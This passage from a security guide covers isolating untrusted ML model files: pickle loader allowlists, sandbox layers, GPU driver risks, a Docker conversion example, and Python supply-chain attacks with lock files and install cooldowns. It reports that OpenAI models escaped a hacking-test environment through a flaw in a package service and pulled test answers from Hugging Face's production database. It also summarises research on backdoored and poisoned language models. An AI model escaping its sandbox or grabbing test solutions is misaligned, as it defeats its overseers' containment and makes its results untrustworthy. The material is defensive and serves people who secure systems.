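The 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month, so refusals are common enough to explain why libraries turn the restriction off. But only 36 functions and classes caused all the refusals, and many of these came from NumPy and Transformers. A team that reviews a handful of them could probably open a good share of the refused models.

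### Attacks that use only approved functions

An approved list controls which functions a file can call, but not their order or arguments. An attacker might be able to combine several harmless functions into a harmful program. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on the weights-only loader or PickleBall. The two known flaws in the weights-only loader were instead errors in its checks.

Research outside machine learning suggests that the danger is real. The 2022 study *Pain Pickle* found ways past restricted loaders in other software, but against well-built loaders its method left the attacker to search the approved list by hand. *The Art of Hide and Seek* later automated the search for useful functions, but used them to get past scanners' denylists. The closest example in machine learning is the second Keras flaw that Digregorio and colleagues found, which an attacker could exploit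 using only functions inside Keras.

A longer allowlist gives an attacker more code to exploit. PickleBall's list for flair permits 1,186 imports, although the flair models tested used only 34. Its list of functions that a file may call has 62 entries, of which the models used six. PyTorch's built-in list is small, but it grows with every function that a user or library approves.

Nobody has shown that the current lists are safe against this kind of attack, so PyTorch's advice to run untrusted models in a sandbox still applies when a restricted loader accepts the file.

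## Isolating the load from credentials, data and the network

Scanners miss some attacks and restricted loaders have had flaws, so untrusted code may still run when a model is loaded. If the environment has no credentials, private data or network connection, that code has little to steal and no way to send anything out.

### What an attacker reached from one worker at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows how far an attacker can get when a machine that handles untrusted files has access to credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a data-processing worker. The attacker then took control of the underlying server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

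The attacker accessed some internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. Hugging Face found no sign of changes to public models, datasets or Spaces, and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. When it published this account on 16 July, it was still checking whether the attacker had reached customer or partner data. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the attacker as a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. During an internal test of hacking ability, the models had broken out of OpenAI's test environment and taken the test's solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

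Hugging Face detected the intrusion from a combination of warning signs in its automated monitoring, which uses a language model to help separate real signs from everyday noise. It used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. It then closed the two routes by which the dataset had run code, rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

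Closing those two routes stops a repeat of this attack, but the next attack may use an unknown route. Rapid7, a security company, therefore recommends keeping broad cloud credentials and cluster tokens away from processing workers and isolating the workers from surrounding systems.

Companies that run customers' models have had similar problems. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, used container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, according to the company's *NVIDIAScape*. An attacker's access depends heavily on how the service limits each job, which is why Saraf and Balassiano's backdoored models gave them more access on Microsoft's service than on Google's.

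### What each layer separates

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The layers differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel a hostile program can reach. The start-up times in the table come from *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025).

| Layer | What it separates | What a hostile program could still attack | Start-up |
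|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Files that the account has no permission to open | The host's kernel, the network, any file open to all users | Almost none |
| Container (Docker) | Files, processes and, if configured, the network | The host's kernel | 0.57 s |
| Container with gVisor | The same, plus most system calls | gVisor, then a small part of the host's kernel | 0.68 s |
| Small virtual machine (Kata) | The same as a container, with a kernel of its own | The software that runs the virtual machine | 1.9 s |
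| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The same as Kata | The software that runs the virtual machine | 2.4 s |

A **separate user account** is easy to set up and stops a hostile file from reading the researcher's tokens, provided the home folder's permissions exclude other users. It doesn't restrict network access. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that adds limits on folders, network addresses and system calls without administrator rights. The tool adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time, but it needs Linux 6.12 or later and doesn't protect against flaws in the kernel.

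A **container** gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but its system calls go to the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products that run untrusted code. In the one based on ordinary containers, the program saw the host's kernel version, so any published flaw in that kernel that an ordinary program can trigger would also affect that product.

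gVisor, a tool from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two parts: the Sentry, which handles most system calls itself, and the Gofer, which handles access to files. This makes a flaw in the host's kernel much harder to reach, because the program rarely calls that kernel directly.

A **small virtual machine** runs its own complete kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host.

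Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked how many of 14 system features exploited in past attacks were reachable in each product. Eleven were reachable in the ordinary container, five in gVisor and seven in the product based on Firecracker. But two other products with small virtual machines exposed 11 and 12, no better than the container. The count probably makes virtual machines look weaker than they are, because a reachable feature isn't a working attack, and an attack that compromises only the virtual machine's own kernel does less damage. Still, the product and its settings clearly matter as well as the type of sandbox.

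For most research groups, gVisor is a sensible default for opening a stranger's pickle file. A virtual machine is better if the host holds something very valuable. A separate machine with no credentials or data on it is best.

### What isolation costs

Published start-up times conflict. Wang and Zheng list Firecracker as the fastest, at about 100 milliseconds, compared with 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker, while Moore and Zenla found it the slowest of the three. Moore and Zenla timed the complete start of a container, including the virtual machine around it, and note that lower published figures for Firecracker cover only the machine's boot. Both pairs developed a rival tool, so both had an interest in the outcome. Even the slowest result is under three seconds, which hardly matters for a model that took half an hour to download.

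Isolation adds little to calculation time. In Moore and Zenla's processor test, Docker, gVisor and Kata finished within 0.4% of one another. Firecracker ran at half their speed, probably because its management software made poor use of the four available processors. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no penalty for calculations or ordinary memory access.

Programs that make many system calls or open many files slow down more. Compiling the Linux kernel, which does both, took at least 1.6 times as long with gVisor or Kata as with Docker, judging by Moore and Zenla's percentages. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor slowed sequential file reading by roughly 20 to 40%. If a disk delivers 500 MB a second, reading a 14 GB model takes 28 seconds, and a 40% slowdown would add about 11 seconds, which is too little to justify skipping isolation.

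Large operators also have to consider memory. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that one of DeepSeek's servers can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 small virtual machines. DeepSeek uses containers for most software tasks and virtual machines for security-sensitive ones. The fourfold difference is important to DeepSeek, which runs about 3 million sandboxes a day on a single group of some 160 servers and has several such groups. For a team that converts five models a week, the difference is unimportant, and the main burdens are the time needed to set up the sandbox and, for some models, GPU problems.

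### How GPU access weakens the barrier

*GPUBreach* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's GPU driver runs with the privileges of the host's kernel. A program with access to the GPU can send requests to that driver, so a flaw in the driver may let the program escape the sandbox.

| Layer | What happens when the program gets a GPU |
|---|---|
| Separate account or container | It uses the host's driver |
| gVisor | gVisor passes approved requests on to the host's driver |
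| Firecracker | It cannot pass a GPU to the virtual machine |
| Kata | It can hand the GPU to the virtual machine |

gVisor's *GPU Support* is frank about this. gVisor still protects the rest of the host's kernel and blocks driver requests that it doesn't recognize, but it is much less effective against flaws in the driver functions that it allows. It also works only with particular driver versions, because NVIDIA can change the format of these requests from one release to the next. Teams therefore have to keep the driver up to date and check that gVisor supports the new version.

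The entries for Firecracker and Kata come from Northflank, a company that sells GPU sandboxes. Attaching a GPU to a virtual machine takes more work than attaching one to a container because it requires suitable hardware and a correct setup.

Some NVIDIA GPUs can also be divided into slices for different users. According to *PAGE404* (2026), containers with separate slices still share one driver on the host. *PAGE404* and *GPUBreach* both present attacks on GPU isolation at the hardware level. Giving an untrusted job a whole GPU avoids the danger from other users but does not protect against flaws in the driver.

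The software that connects a container to the GPU can have flaws too. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a container escape in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which many cloud services use to give containers GPU access. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with administrator rights. A malicious container image could influence this helper and take complete control of the host. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and affects versions up to 1.17.7. Wiz had reported a similar escape, CVE-2024-0132, the year before.

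A third flaw followed in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a timing error in versions up to 1.19.0 that could let an attacker run code and gain extra privileges, and gives it a preliminary score of 8.5. Red Hat opened the bug tracker entry, *CVE-2026-24260 NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2026), on 1 July. Version 1.19.1 fixes the flaw, so a machine that gives containers access to a GPU should have at least that version.

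The 2025 attack came from the container image. A hostile pickle file inside a team's own image would not have triggered the attack, because the helper finishes before anything opens the file. This is a good reason for teams to build their own image instead of using one that came with the model.

The simplest protection is to convert the file without access to a GPU. Conversion only copies numbers, which a CPU does well, so a GPU isn't needed until the weights are in safetensors format.

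### A complete example

Suppose a team needs `example-lab/translator`, which is available only as a pickle file. The team has built an image called `model-tools:1` with PyTorch, safetensors and Hugging Face's download tool. If it has a disposable machine or virtual machine, it does the work there.

The first container has network access and downloads the file at a pinned revision, but never opens it:

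```bash
mkdir -p scripts approved
sudo install -d -o 10001 -g 10001 incoming output

docker run --rm --user 10001:10001 --env HOME=/tmp \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --mount "type=bind,src=$PWD/incoming,dst=/incoming" \
  model-tools:1 \
  hf download example-lab/translator pytorch_model.bin \
    --revision 3f9c1e7a5b2d4806c9e1f7a3b5d2084c6e9f1a7b \
    --local-dir /incoming
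```

Downloading a public model doesn't require a hub token. If the publisher restricts access, the team should create a token that can only read that model's repository and give it only to the container that loads the model.

The second container opens the file without a network connection. Its settings go into a list, so that the test and the conversion run under exactly the same restrictions:

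```bash
box=(--rm --runtime runsc --network none
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=1g
  --user 10001:10001 --env HOME=/tmp
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges
  --pids-limit 512 --memory 16g --cpus 4
  --mount "type=bind,src=$PWD/incoming,dst=/incoming,readonly"
  --mount "type=bind,src=$PWD/scripts,dst=/scripts,readonly"
  --mount "type=bind,src=$PWD/output,dst=/output")
```

| Setting | Effect |
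|---|---|
| `--runtime runsc` | Uses gVisor, which an administrator has to install first |
| `--network none` | Removes all connections to other machines |
| `--read-only` | Stops changes to the container's own system files |
| `--tmpfs` | Provides a temporary folder in memory, which disappears afterwards |
| `--user`, `--cap-drop`, `no-new-privileges` | Run the program as an ordinary user who can't gain administrator rights |
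| `--pids-limit`, `--memory`, `--cpus` | Keep a faulty or hostile file from exhausting the machine |
| `readonly` on a folder | Stops the program from changing the downloaded file or the scripts |

Docker shares the user's home folder with a container only if the run command specifies it, and tokens in environment variables normally stay outside the container too. The team should never share the home folder for convenience. It also should not share Docker's control socket, a file through which programs send commands to Docker, because access to the socket amounts to control of the host.

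**Testing the restrictions.** Before opening the model, the team saves this script as `scripts/check.py`. It tries one harmless action for each restriction:

```python
import os, socket

def attempt(name, action):
    try:
        action()
        print("ALLOWED:", name)
    except OSError as error:
        print("blocked:", name, "-", error)

token = "/home/alice/.cache/huggingface/token"

attempt("network", lambda: socket.create_connection(("1.1.1.1", 443), 5))
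attempt("change the input", lambda: open("/incoming/test", "w"))
attempt("change the system", lambda: open("/usr/test", "w"))
attempt("read the hub token", lambda: open(token))
attempt("write the output", lambda: open("/output/test", "w"))
print("Variables:", sorted(os.environ))
```

```bash
docker run "${box[@]}" model-tools:1 python /scripts/check.py
```

The script should report the first four actions as blocked and the last as allowed, and the list of variables should contain no tokens or keys. The path to the token has to match a real file on the host, or the read will fail simply because the file doesn't exist. The team should also run the script once without `--network none` and confirm that it reports the network as allowed. Otherwise, a fault in the script or a firewall elsewhere could make the sandbox appear isolated when it isn't.

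**Converting the file.** The conversion code given earlier goes into `scripts/convert.py`, with its file names changed to `/incoming/pytorch_model.bin` and `/output/model.safetensors`.

```bash
docker run "${box[@]}" model-tools:1 python /scripts/convert.py
```

The script holds up to three copies of the weights in memory, so the 16 GB limit suits files of up to about 5 GB. It loads them in PyTorch's weights-only mode. If a file won't load in that mode and the team can't approve the function it needs, this isolated environment is the place to load it without the restriction.

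**Taking out the result.** Hostile code could have written anything to the output folder, so the team takes only the one file it expects:

```bash
f=output/model.safetensors
if [ -f "$f" ] && [ ! -L "$f" ]; then
    install -m 444 "$f" approved/model.safetensors
    sha256sum approved/model.safetensors
fi
```

The second condition rejects links because the copy command would follow one, even to something private on the host. The team then opens the copy in a new container with the same restrictions, to confirm that the safetensors library accepts it and that the arrays have the expected names and sizes. The container must be new because hostile code could have faked the results in the old one. Finally, the team deletes the other two folders.

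### Why to remove both the credentials and the network

To steal credentials, an attack needs access to them and a way to send them out. Removing either one is enough in principle, but either measure can fail. Somebody may leave a token in a settings file, or a firewall may allow more traffic than its owner thinks. With both measures in place, one such mistake isn't enough for the theft to succeed.

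Blocking network access also stops attacks that download their main program, as the fake Privacy Filter did, and reverse shells, which need a connection to the attacker. On a cloud machine, it cuts off the internal address from which programs obtain temporary credentials. People easily forget this source because it doesn't appear in any file on the disk.

A partly open network is much weaker than a closed one. The AI agent's malicious model, for example, sent its stolen secrets to Hugging Face. Wang and Zheng warn about lists of permitted addresses because an attacker may control something behind an address that the user has good reason to allow. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, only an internal service for installing packages. According to OpenAI, its models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out.

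It is better to split the work between two containers, as in the example above. One has network access but never opens the untrusted file, and the other opens the file but has no network access. Wang and Zheng recommend this kind of division for AI agents.

Hostile code that runs during conversion could hide data in the converted weights, which then leave the sandbox. This hardly matters if the sandbox held only the downloaded model. But if it also held private data, anyone who later published the weights might publish some of that data too. Conversion should therefore happen before any training, in a sandbox without private data.

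### What stops working without a network

Many libraries download something while they load a model, often without telling the user. With the network closed, the load fails with an error or waits a long time for a reply. Common causes are:

- a call that names a model on the hub instead of a local folder
- a tokenizer or configuration that sits in another repository
- an image model that fetches standard weights for one of its parts
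- language data or evaluation code that a library keeps on its own site
- experiment trackers that send results to an online service

With `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`, a file missing from the local folder causes an immediate error instead of a long wait. Hostile code can ignore this setting, so the container still needs `--network none`.

The error usually names the missing file. The team can then download it in the first container, at a pinned revision, and load again. A complicated model may take a few rounds, but the team ends up with a complete list of what the model needs, which also makes the work easier to reproduce. Experiment trackers can usually write to a local folder, and the team can upload the results later from another environment.

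People under time pressure tend to reopen the network as a one-time exception. Before they do, they should at least find out what the load is trying to fetch. A connection attempt that they can't attribute to any of the libraries is a warning sign. Rapid7 lists similar signs for workers that process datasets, including unexpected attempts to read environment variables or contact the cloud's credential service.

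### What isolation leaves open

**Flaws in the sandbox.** Any layer can have bugs that a hostile file may exploit, including the kernel, gVisor, the virtual machine software and the GPU driver. A sandbox can also leak information without a complete escape. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* examines how sandboxes that use the same stored files can reveal their activity to each other, and notes that gVisor doesn't necessarily give each sandbox its own copy of such files. Updates reduce the risk from bugs. Leaks between sandboxes are mostly a problem for services that run many customers' jobs on one machine.

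A file that loads in a sandbox without suspicious activity may still be malicious, because its code may act only after a certain date, on a certain type of machine or when somebody first uses the model. If the team then trusts the original pickle file and opens it on a workstation, the attack runs there with full access. A model that needs its publisher's Python code needs the same isolation every time it runs.

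An attacker can train a model to behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase, and then to give wrong answers or write insecure code. Such a backdoor consists only of weight values, so converting the model to safetensors preserves it, scanners for malicious code can't detect it, and loading the model does nothing malicious that a sandbox could block.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute described experiments in which they planted backdoors in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Adding about 250 documents to the training data was enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. More complicated behaviours might need more documents. The experiments concern an outsider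 who slips text into somebody else's training data. A malicious publisher has an easier job, since they control the training and can use as many examples as they like.

Detection is harder because the user doesn't know the trigger. Ordinary tests will almost never contain it, so good benchmark scores are weak evidence that a model is safe. Further training may not remove the behavior. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2024, models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year kept doing so after standard safety training.

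In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft presented a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers in a model's weights and behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests which fragments change its behaviour suspiciously. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same output. A backdoor that makes code slightly less secure in many different ways is harder to detect, and a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

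The choice of publisher matters more for backdoors than for malicious code, because a sandbox can contain malicious code but can't correct a backdoored model's answers. A team can still limit how much depends on those answers. It can sandbox any code the model writes, have a person review that code before anyone installs it, and keep an agent that uses the model away from credentials and from tools it doesn't need.

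## Managing packages, containers and updates

A sandbox limits what a model's files can do while they load, but most of the software inside it also comes from third parties. A team that has converted its weights to safetensors may still install dozens of packages to run the model, any of which could contain code that steals the credentials the team was protecting.

### How a model brings software with it

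Many model repositories include a `requirements.txt` file, which lists the packages the model's code needs. These usually come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish. Each package can require others, called indirect dependencies, which the installer fetches automatically. LiteLLM, a library for calling language models from many companies, is often installed this way. After an attack in March 2026, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed people who had never installed the library themselves among those possibly affected, because an agent framework could have installed it for them.

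A repository without such a list can still lead a user to install a package. When remote code imports a missing package, Transformers stops with an error that names the package and suggests the command to install it. The model's publisher chose that name, so the user should check it before running the command.

| Route | What it installs | What people overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements file | Packages and their indirect dependencies | A name without a version usually gets the newest release |
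| Container image | A complete system with its packages | A tag such as `latest` can point to a different image tomorrow |
| Notebook | Packages from an install command, often in the first cell | The command runs again in every new session |
| Build workflow | Tools for testing and packaging software | The server may hold keys for publishing |

A repository that passes review can still install malicious code later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a script required a package without specifying a version. The package was harmless or did not exist at the time of review. The attacker could then publish a malicious version, which the next run would install even though the script had not changed.

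### Code that runs before any model loads

A Python package can come as source code, which the installer must build, or as a prebuilt file called a wheel, which it only unpacks. Building a source package can run any code its author wrote. Unpacking a wheel runs none of the package's code, but that code can run soon afterwards.

Two malicious versions of the Python library LiteLLM appeared in March 2026. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), version 1.82.7 ran hidden code when a program imported one of the library's modules. Version 1.82.8 also included a `.pth` file. These files normally tell Python where to look for modules, but they can also contain commands that run every time Python starts. The malware therefore ran in every Python program in the environment where LiteLLM was installed, including programs that never used the library.

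An attack in May 2026 used the simpler method. LiteLLM, which was not affected, reports that version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the package for calling Mistral's models, ran malware as soon as a program imported it. Safe formats, scanners for model files and restricted loaders don't stop any of these attacks, because the code runs before a model is involved.

### A cryptocurrency miner in Ultralytics

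In December 2024, an attacker put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, the package for running recent YOLO models. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the entry point to the project's GitHub workflow, which automatically built the package from the source code. The attacker tampered with a cache of files that the workflow reused. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 on PyPI contained the miner, although the source code on GitHub did not.

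The project removed both versions and released a clean one. The attacker then published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, with an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

The malicious packages were available for over 12 hours, according to Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*. There seems to be no count of their downloads, but the package normally gets hundreds of thousands a day, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*. Gooding (2024) reports in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* that users noticed the attack because the published code differed from the code on GitHub and their processors were running at 100%. Malware that only copied passwords would not have caused that processor load.

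### Two attacks on LiteLLM

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build workflow. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the workflow always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking a digest. When attackers published a malicious version of the scanner, the workflow installed it and exposed LiteLLM's publishing token. The attackers used the token to upload two versions of LiteLLM that stole cloud keys, passwords and login keys.

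PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads and puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM says the packages were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the downloads better, because LiteLLM normally has around 1,700 installs a minute, or only 68,000 in 40 minutes.

PyPI estimated from the same numbers that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM's installs did not specify a version. Without fixed versions, a team that rebuilt its environment once a day at a random time had about an 11% chance of doing so while a malicious version was available, and a server that rebuilt every hour was certain to get one.

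The attack ended partly by chance. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a user investigated after his machine ran out of memory. The malware had started a new Python process, which triggered the `.pth` file again, in an endless loop. In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Those companies had reason to replace their keys, though the link doesn't prove that attackers entered all of their systems.

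LiteLLM then tightened its release process. The new measures included short-lived publishing credentials, signed container images and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. That week, however, the team had temporarily given more people permission to publish.

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The attacker had login tokens for three engineers' GitHub accounts, and used one account to change the release process, another to approve the release and the third to delete the records. LiteLLM believes the tokens came from the logs of an internal server that was open to the internet. These details come from the first day of the investigation, and LiteLLM has since warned that some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete.

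The malicious version was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. Nobody seems to have published a download count, but LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week by then, or roughly 240,000 in a normal period of that length. If 40 to 50% again took the newest version, the malicious release had around 100,000 downloads. About four and a half hours after the theft, the attacker was already testing stolen cloud keys and checking whether they gave access to AI models.

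### What an installer can refuse

A lock file records the exact version and digest of every package, including the indirect dependencies. PyPI recommends several tools that create one, such as `pip-compile`:

```bash
pip-compile --generate-hashes requirements.in
pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: \
    -r requirements.txt
```

Here `requirements.in` is the short handwritten list, and `requirements.txt` becomes the lock file. The second command rejects any package that isn't in the lock file and any file whose digest doesn't match the one recorded there. The output of `pip freeze` doesn't offer this protection because it lists versions but no digests.

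A team with an existing lock file would have been safe from all the malicious releases above. But if someone had updated the file during an attack, it would have recorded the malicious version, and the whole team would have installed it. The team should therefore review every update to the lock file.

The setting `--only-binary :all:` accepts only wheels, so no build script runs during installation. It would not have stopped the October attack, because all seven malicious files were wheels, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*. Some packages with GPU code come only as source, but the team can build those once in a sandbox without credentials and keep the resulting wheel.

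Installers should also get each package from one trusted index. With pip's `--extra-index-url` option, a package of the same name on a second index can replace the intended one. This happened in December 2022 to PyTorch's test builds, which needed a package called `torchtriton` from PyTorch's own index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package of the same name to PyPI, and pip installed that one instead. PyTorch asked everyone who had installed a test build for Linux through pip between 25 and 30 December to remove it. A company can avoid the problem by running a single internal index that takes each package from one approved source.

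Container images need the same care as packages. In October, four tags for LiteLLM's image, including `latest`, delivered the malicious build for about two and a half hours. A publisher can move a tag to a different image, but a request that ends in `@sha256:` and a digest always gets the same one. The digest also helps after an attack, when a team needs to know which image it ran. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that finding `latest` in a configuration file doesn't establish this.

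In March, by contrast, people who used LiteLLM's official image were safe because the image used pinned package versions. A team that builds its own image should pin the base image's digest and the version of everything it adds.

### Credentials and attestations for publishers

PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature replaces permanent publishing tokens with ones that expire soon after a release, so an attacker has little time to use a stolen token. Ultralytics had adopted the feature but still had an old permanent token, which the attacker used for the second pair of releases. Teams that publish their own packages should revoke old tokens when they switch. The feature does not stop an attacker who controls the release process, as in the October attack, because the attacker can use that process to publish.

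A package attestation links a file on PyPI to the repository and workflow that produced it. As with models, this doesn't show the contents are harmless. The first two malicious Ultralytics versions came from the project's real workflow, so an installer that required an attestation would have accepted them. It would have refused the other two, which had no attestation.

The source named in the build record also matters. The record for LiteLLM's October image named `Berri-AI/litellm` as its source instead of the real project, `BerriAI/litellm`. A program that only looked for a valid signature would have accepted the image, though it would have rejected it if it had also compared the source with the exact expected name.

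### Package names invented by coding assistants

Language models that write code sometimes import packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish a package under a name that models often invent and wait for somebody to install it. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and found that almost 20% of the packages in them did not exist. The rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones.

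When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts that had led to invented package names, 43% of those names came back in all ten attempts, so an attacker could discover likely names by asking similar questions. The models tested are now several generations old, and current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. But coding agents can install packages without a person reading the command first, so each remaining mistake is more likely to do harm.

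Checking that a package exists isn't enough, because an attacker may already have registered the name. A person should look for the name in the documentation of the project that supposedly needs it, then check the package's age and its link to a source repository. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, so users can't assume that anyone has vetted an unfamiliar one. An agent that can install only from a reviewed lock file can't install a package under an invented name.

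### How many attacks a seven-day wait would avoid

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes an installer ignore releases less than a set number of days old. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, Willison summarizes the engineer William Woodruff's 2025 argument for it, which is that most malicious releases disappear within hours, so people who update on the first day take most of the risk.

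Support has since spread quickly. The Python installer uv accepted waits in days from December 2025 and pip did so from April 2026, according to Willison's list. These settings tell each of them to wait a week:

```toml
# ~/.config/uv/uv.toml
exclude-newer = "P7D"
```

```ini
# ~/.config/pip/pip.conf
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P7D
```

The next table compares waits of one, three and seven days against eleven compromises, including some outside machine learning.

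| Compromised software | Time online | Shortest wait that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 h 44 min on PyPI | 1 day |
| `chalk`, `debug` and other JavaScript packages, September 2025 | About 2 hours | 1 day |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | 1 day |
| Telnyx, a package attacked in the same campaign | 3 h 42 min | 1 day |
| axios, Solana web3.js, ua-parser-js and Ledger Connect Kit | Hours | 1 day |
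| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Over 12 hours | Probably 1 day |
| `torchtriton`, December 2022 | Up to 5 days | 7 days |
| xz, a Linux compression tool, 2024 | About 5 weeks | None of the three |

A seven-day wait would have avoided ten of the eleven attacks in the table, and a one-day wait would have avoided nine. The true share is probably lower, because well-known attacks are mostly ones that somebody caught quickly, and the table can't include undiscovered attacks. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviewed 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concluded that a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases.

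Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, waits three days by default before proposing a new release. Waiting seven days gives more protection when a malicious release takes longer to discover, as the `torchtriton` case shows, and has little downside if security fixes are exempt.

Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026) quotes a GitHub product manager as saying that a wait does little to stop dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own maintainer or compromised build systems. The xz attack fits the first category, but compromised build systems produced the malicious versions of Ultralytics and the October version of LiteLLM, and a wait would have avoided both. Whether a wait helps depends on how soon somebody notices the malicious release, however the attacker got in.

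Automatic updates can spread an attack very quickly if they install new releases without a waiting period. During the attack on axios in March 2026, 895 repositories upgraded to the malicious version, according to GitGuardian's *Renovate & Dependabot*. Update tools opened 95 of these upgrades, and projects merged them automatically, some with no human involvement.

### Who installs first?

Waiting to install new releases seems to depend on other people taking the risk of installing them first. In *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, quad argues that if everyone waited a week, everyone would discover an attack a week later, and proposes offering each release to a growing share of users.

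Someone in the same discussion replied that security companies find these attacks by scanning new releases, and have a commercial reason to be first. The evidence is mixed. In October, several companies noticed the malicious LiteLLM release within six minutes. In March, however, a user noticed the attack when their machine ran out of memory, and users also raised the alarm about Ultralytics. If nobody had installed those releases, scanners alone might have taken longer to find them.

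Even so, waiting makes sense for a research group. Scanners can look for malware in a release without running it on a machine with valuable credentials, which is much better than finding the malware after thousands of users install it. PyPI also needs time to act after a warning. In March, 72 minutes passed between the first report and the quarantine, nearly half of the total time online. Waiting protects people during that delay, no matter who sent the report.

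An attacker could program malware to stay inactive for a week, but scanners could inspect it during that time. An attacker might also try to avoid the wait by adding a malicious file to an old, trusted release. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old and knows of no confirmed attack that used this method. A lock file also blocks this method, because the added file has a different digest.

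### What waiting costs

Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes a company that enforces a seven-day wait for Python and JavaScript packages through its own proxy. In the first twelve days the proxy refused 71 downloads, or about six a day, and all the ones Jurković checked were normal releases. These refusals cause little inconvenience if an older version will do. Waiting can also save work, since *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites evidence that developers often have to return to an earlier version after a faulty release.

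A proxy also has the advantage of not relying on everyone's settings. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) mentions a compromise in which an old version of the JavaScript installer pnpm ignored the setting that delays installing new releases. A team should test its own setting by requesting a package released that day, which the installer should refuse.

The more serious drawback of waiting periods is that they delay security fixes. When a project publishes a fix, attackers can study the change to find the flaw. LiteLLM warns that AI agents can now use a public fix to plan an attack before users have had time to upgrade, and it plans to give customers its most urgent fixes privately first. Most tools with waiting periods therefore exempt security fixes. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) confirms that Dependabot still proposes security updates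 immediately.

### Old versions with known flaws

People who never update avoid new malicious releases but keep every old flaw. A lock file blocks fixes just as pinning a model does.

Digregorio and colleagues counted Keras downloads by version, and two versions from 2023 came second and third, which suggests that old versions stay in use for a long time. The count favoured the newly patched version 3.9.0 because it ended the day before the next release. No other 3.x version had more than 500,000 downloads. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, since automatic builds fetch the same version repeatedly, and many users may never load a stranger's model. The downloads still show that a large group of users had not moved to a patched version.

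Automatic update proposals often don't lead to prompt security fixes. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Java projects and the security fixes they needed. In the 542 cases where the project used Dependabot's security updates, 64% of the fixes arrived more than 30 days late and 47% more than 90 days late. Dependabot can open a proposal promptly, but a developer still has to accept it. A seven-day wait for ordinary releases is short compared with these delays.

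*YUL* (2026) points out that an update tool monitoring a repository can't detect an outdated package until a developer uploads the project, so the developer's machine may run the vulnerable version in the meantime. The team should check for known flaws where people install packages as well as in the shared repository.

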